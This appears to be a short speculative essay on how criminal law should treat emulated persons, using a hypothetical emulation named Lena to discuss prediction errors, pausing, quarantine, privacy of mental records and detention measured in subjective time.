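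Predictions of serious violence are often wrong because it is rare. Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 will seriously hurt somebody, and a test correctly flags 8 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 990. A state that detained everyone the test flagged would lock up 99 harmless people along with the 8 dangerous ones. Most countries would not accept this for the general public, so they should not accept it for disabled people or emulated persons.

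Suppose Lena threatens to publish her clients' bank details. Police could arrest a biological bookkeeper who did the same, and a judge could keep her away from the files and clients. The equivalent for Lena would be to block her access to the clients' systems while leaving her able to reach her lawyer, supporter and sister. Nobody should edit out her anger, because courts do not order brain surgery to make suspects less angry.

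Pausing Lena would normally go too far, since it would prevent her from talking to a lawyer, which an arrested person can do. There might be an exception while a crime was in progress. At a thousand times normal speed, she would have almost 17 minutes to act during each second of outside time, so police could not rely on a telephone call to stop her. Bystanders may use reasonable force to stop anyone from committing a serious crime. Pausing her for a few minutes, until an engineer had blocked her access to the files, would be comparable to grabbing a man's arm. Afterward she should resume, possibly at normal speed so that the police could supervise her.

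Quarantine would also apply to her on the same terms as to anyone else. If malicious code in her file could spread to other emulated persons, an official could disconnect her from them, just as a health officer can isolate someone with infectious tuberculosis. She should keep a safe way to communicate, and the isolation should end once engineers have removed the code.

An operator could also find a violent thought in Lena's records and report it. Biological people have violent thoughts without anyone else knowing, and the law punishes threats and attempts rather than thoughts. If the police could use her records whenever they liked, she would be watched more closely than any other adult. A court should exclude the records unless she chooses to use them in her own defense.

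Finally, any period of detention would need to be measured in both calendar time and the time Lena experiences. Thirty calendar days in custody would last 300 days for her if she ran at ten times normal speed, and three days if she ran at a tenth of normal speed. A judge could require the jail to run her at normal speed, so that she served the same time as anyone else and her family waited no longer than another prisoner's would.
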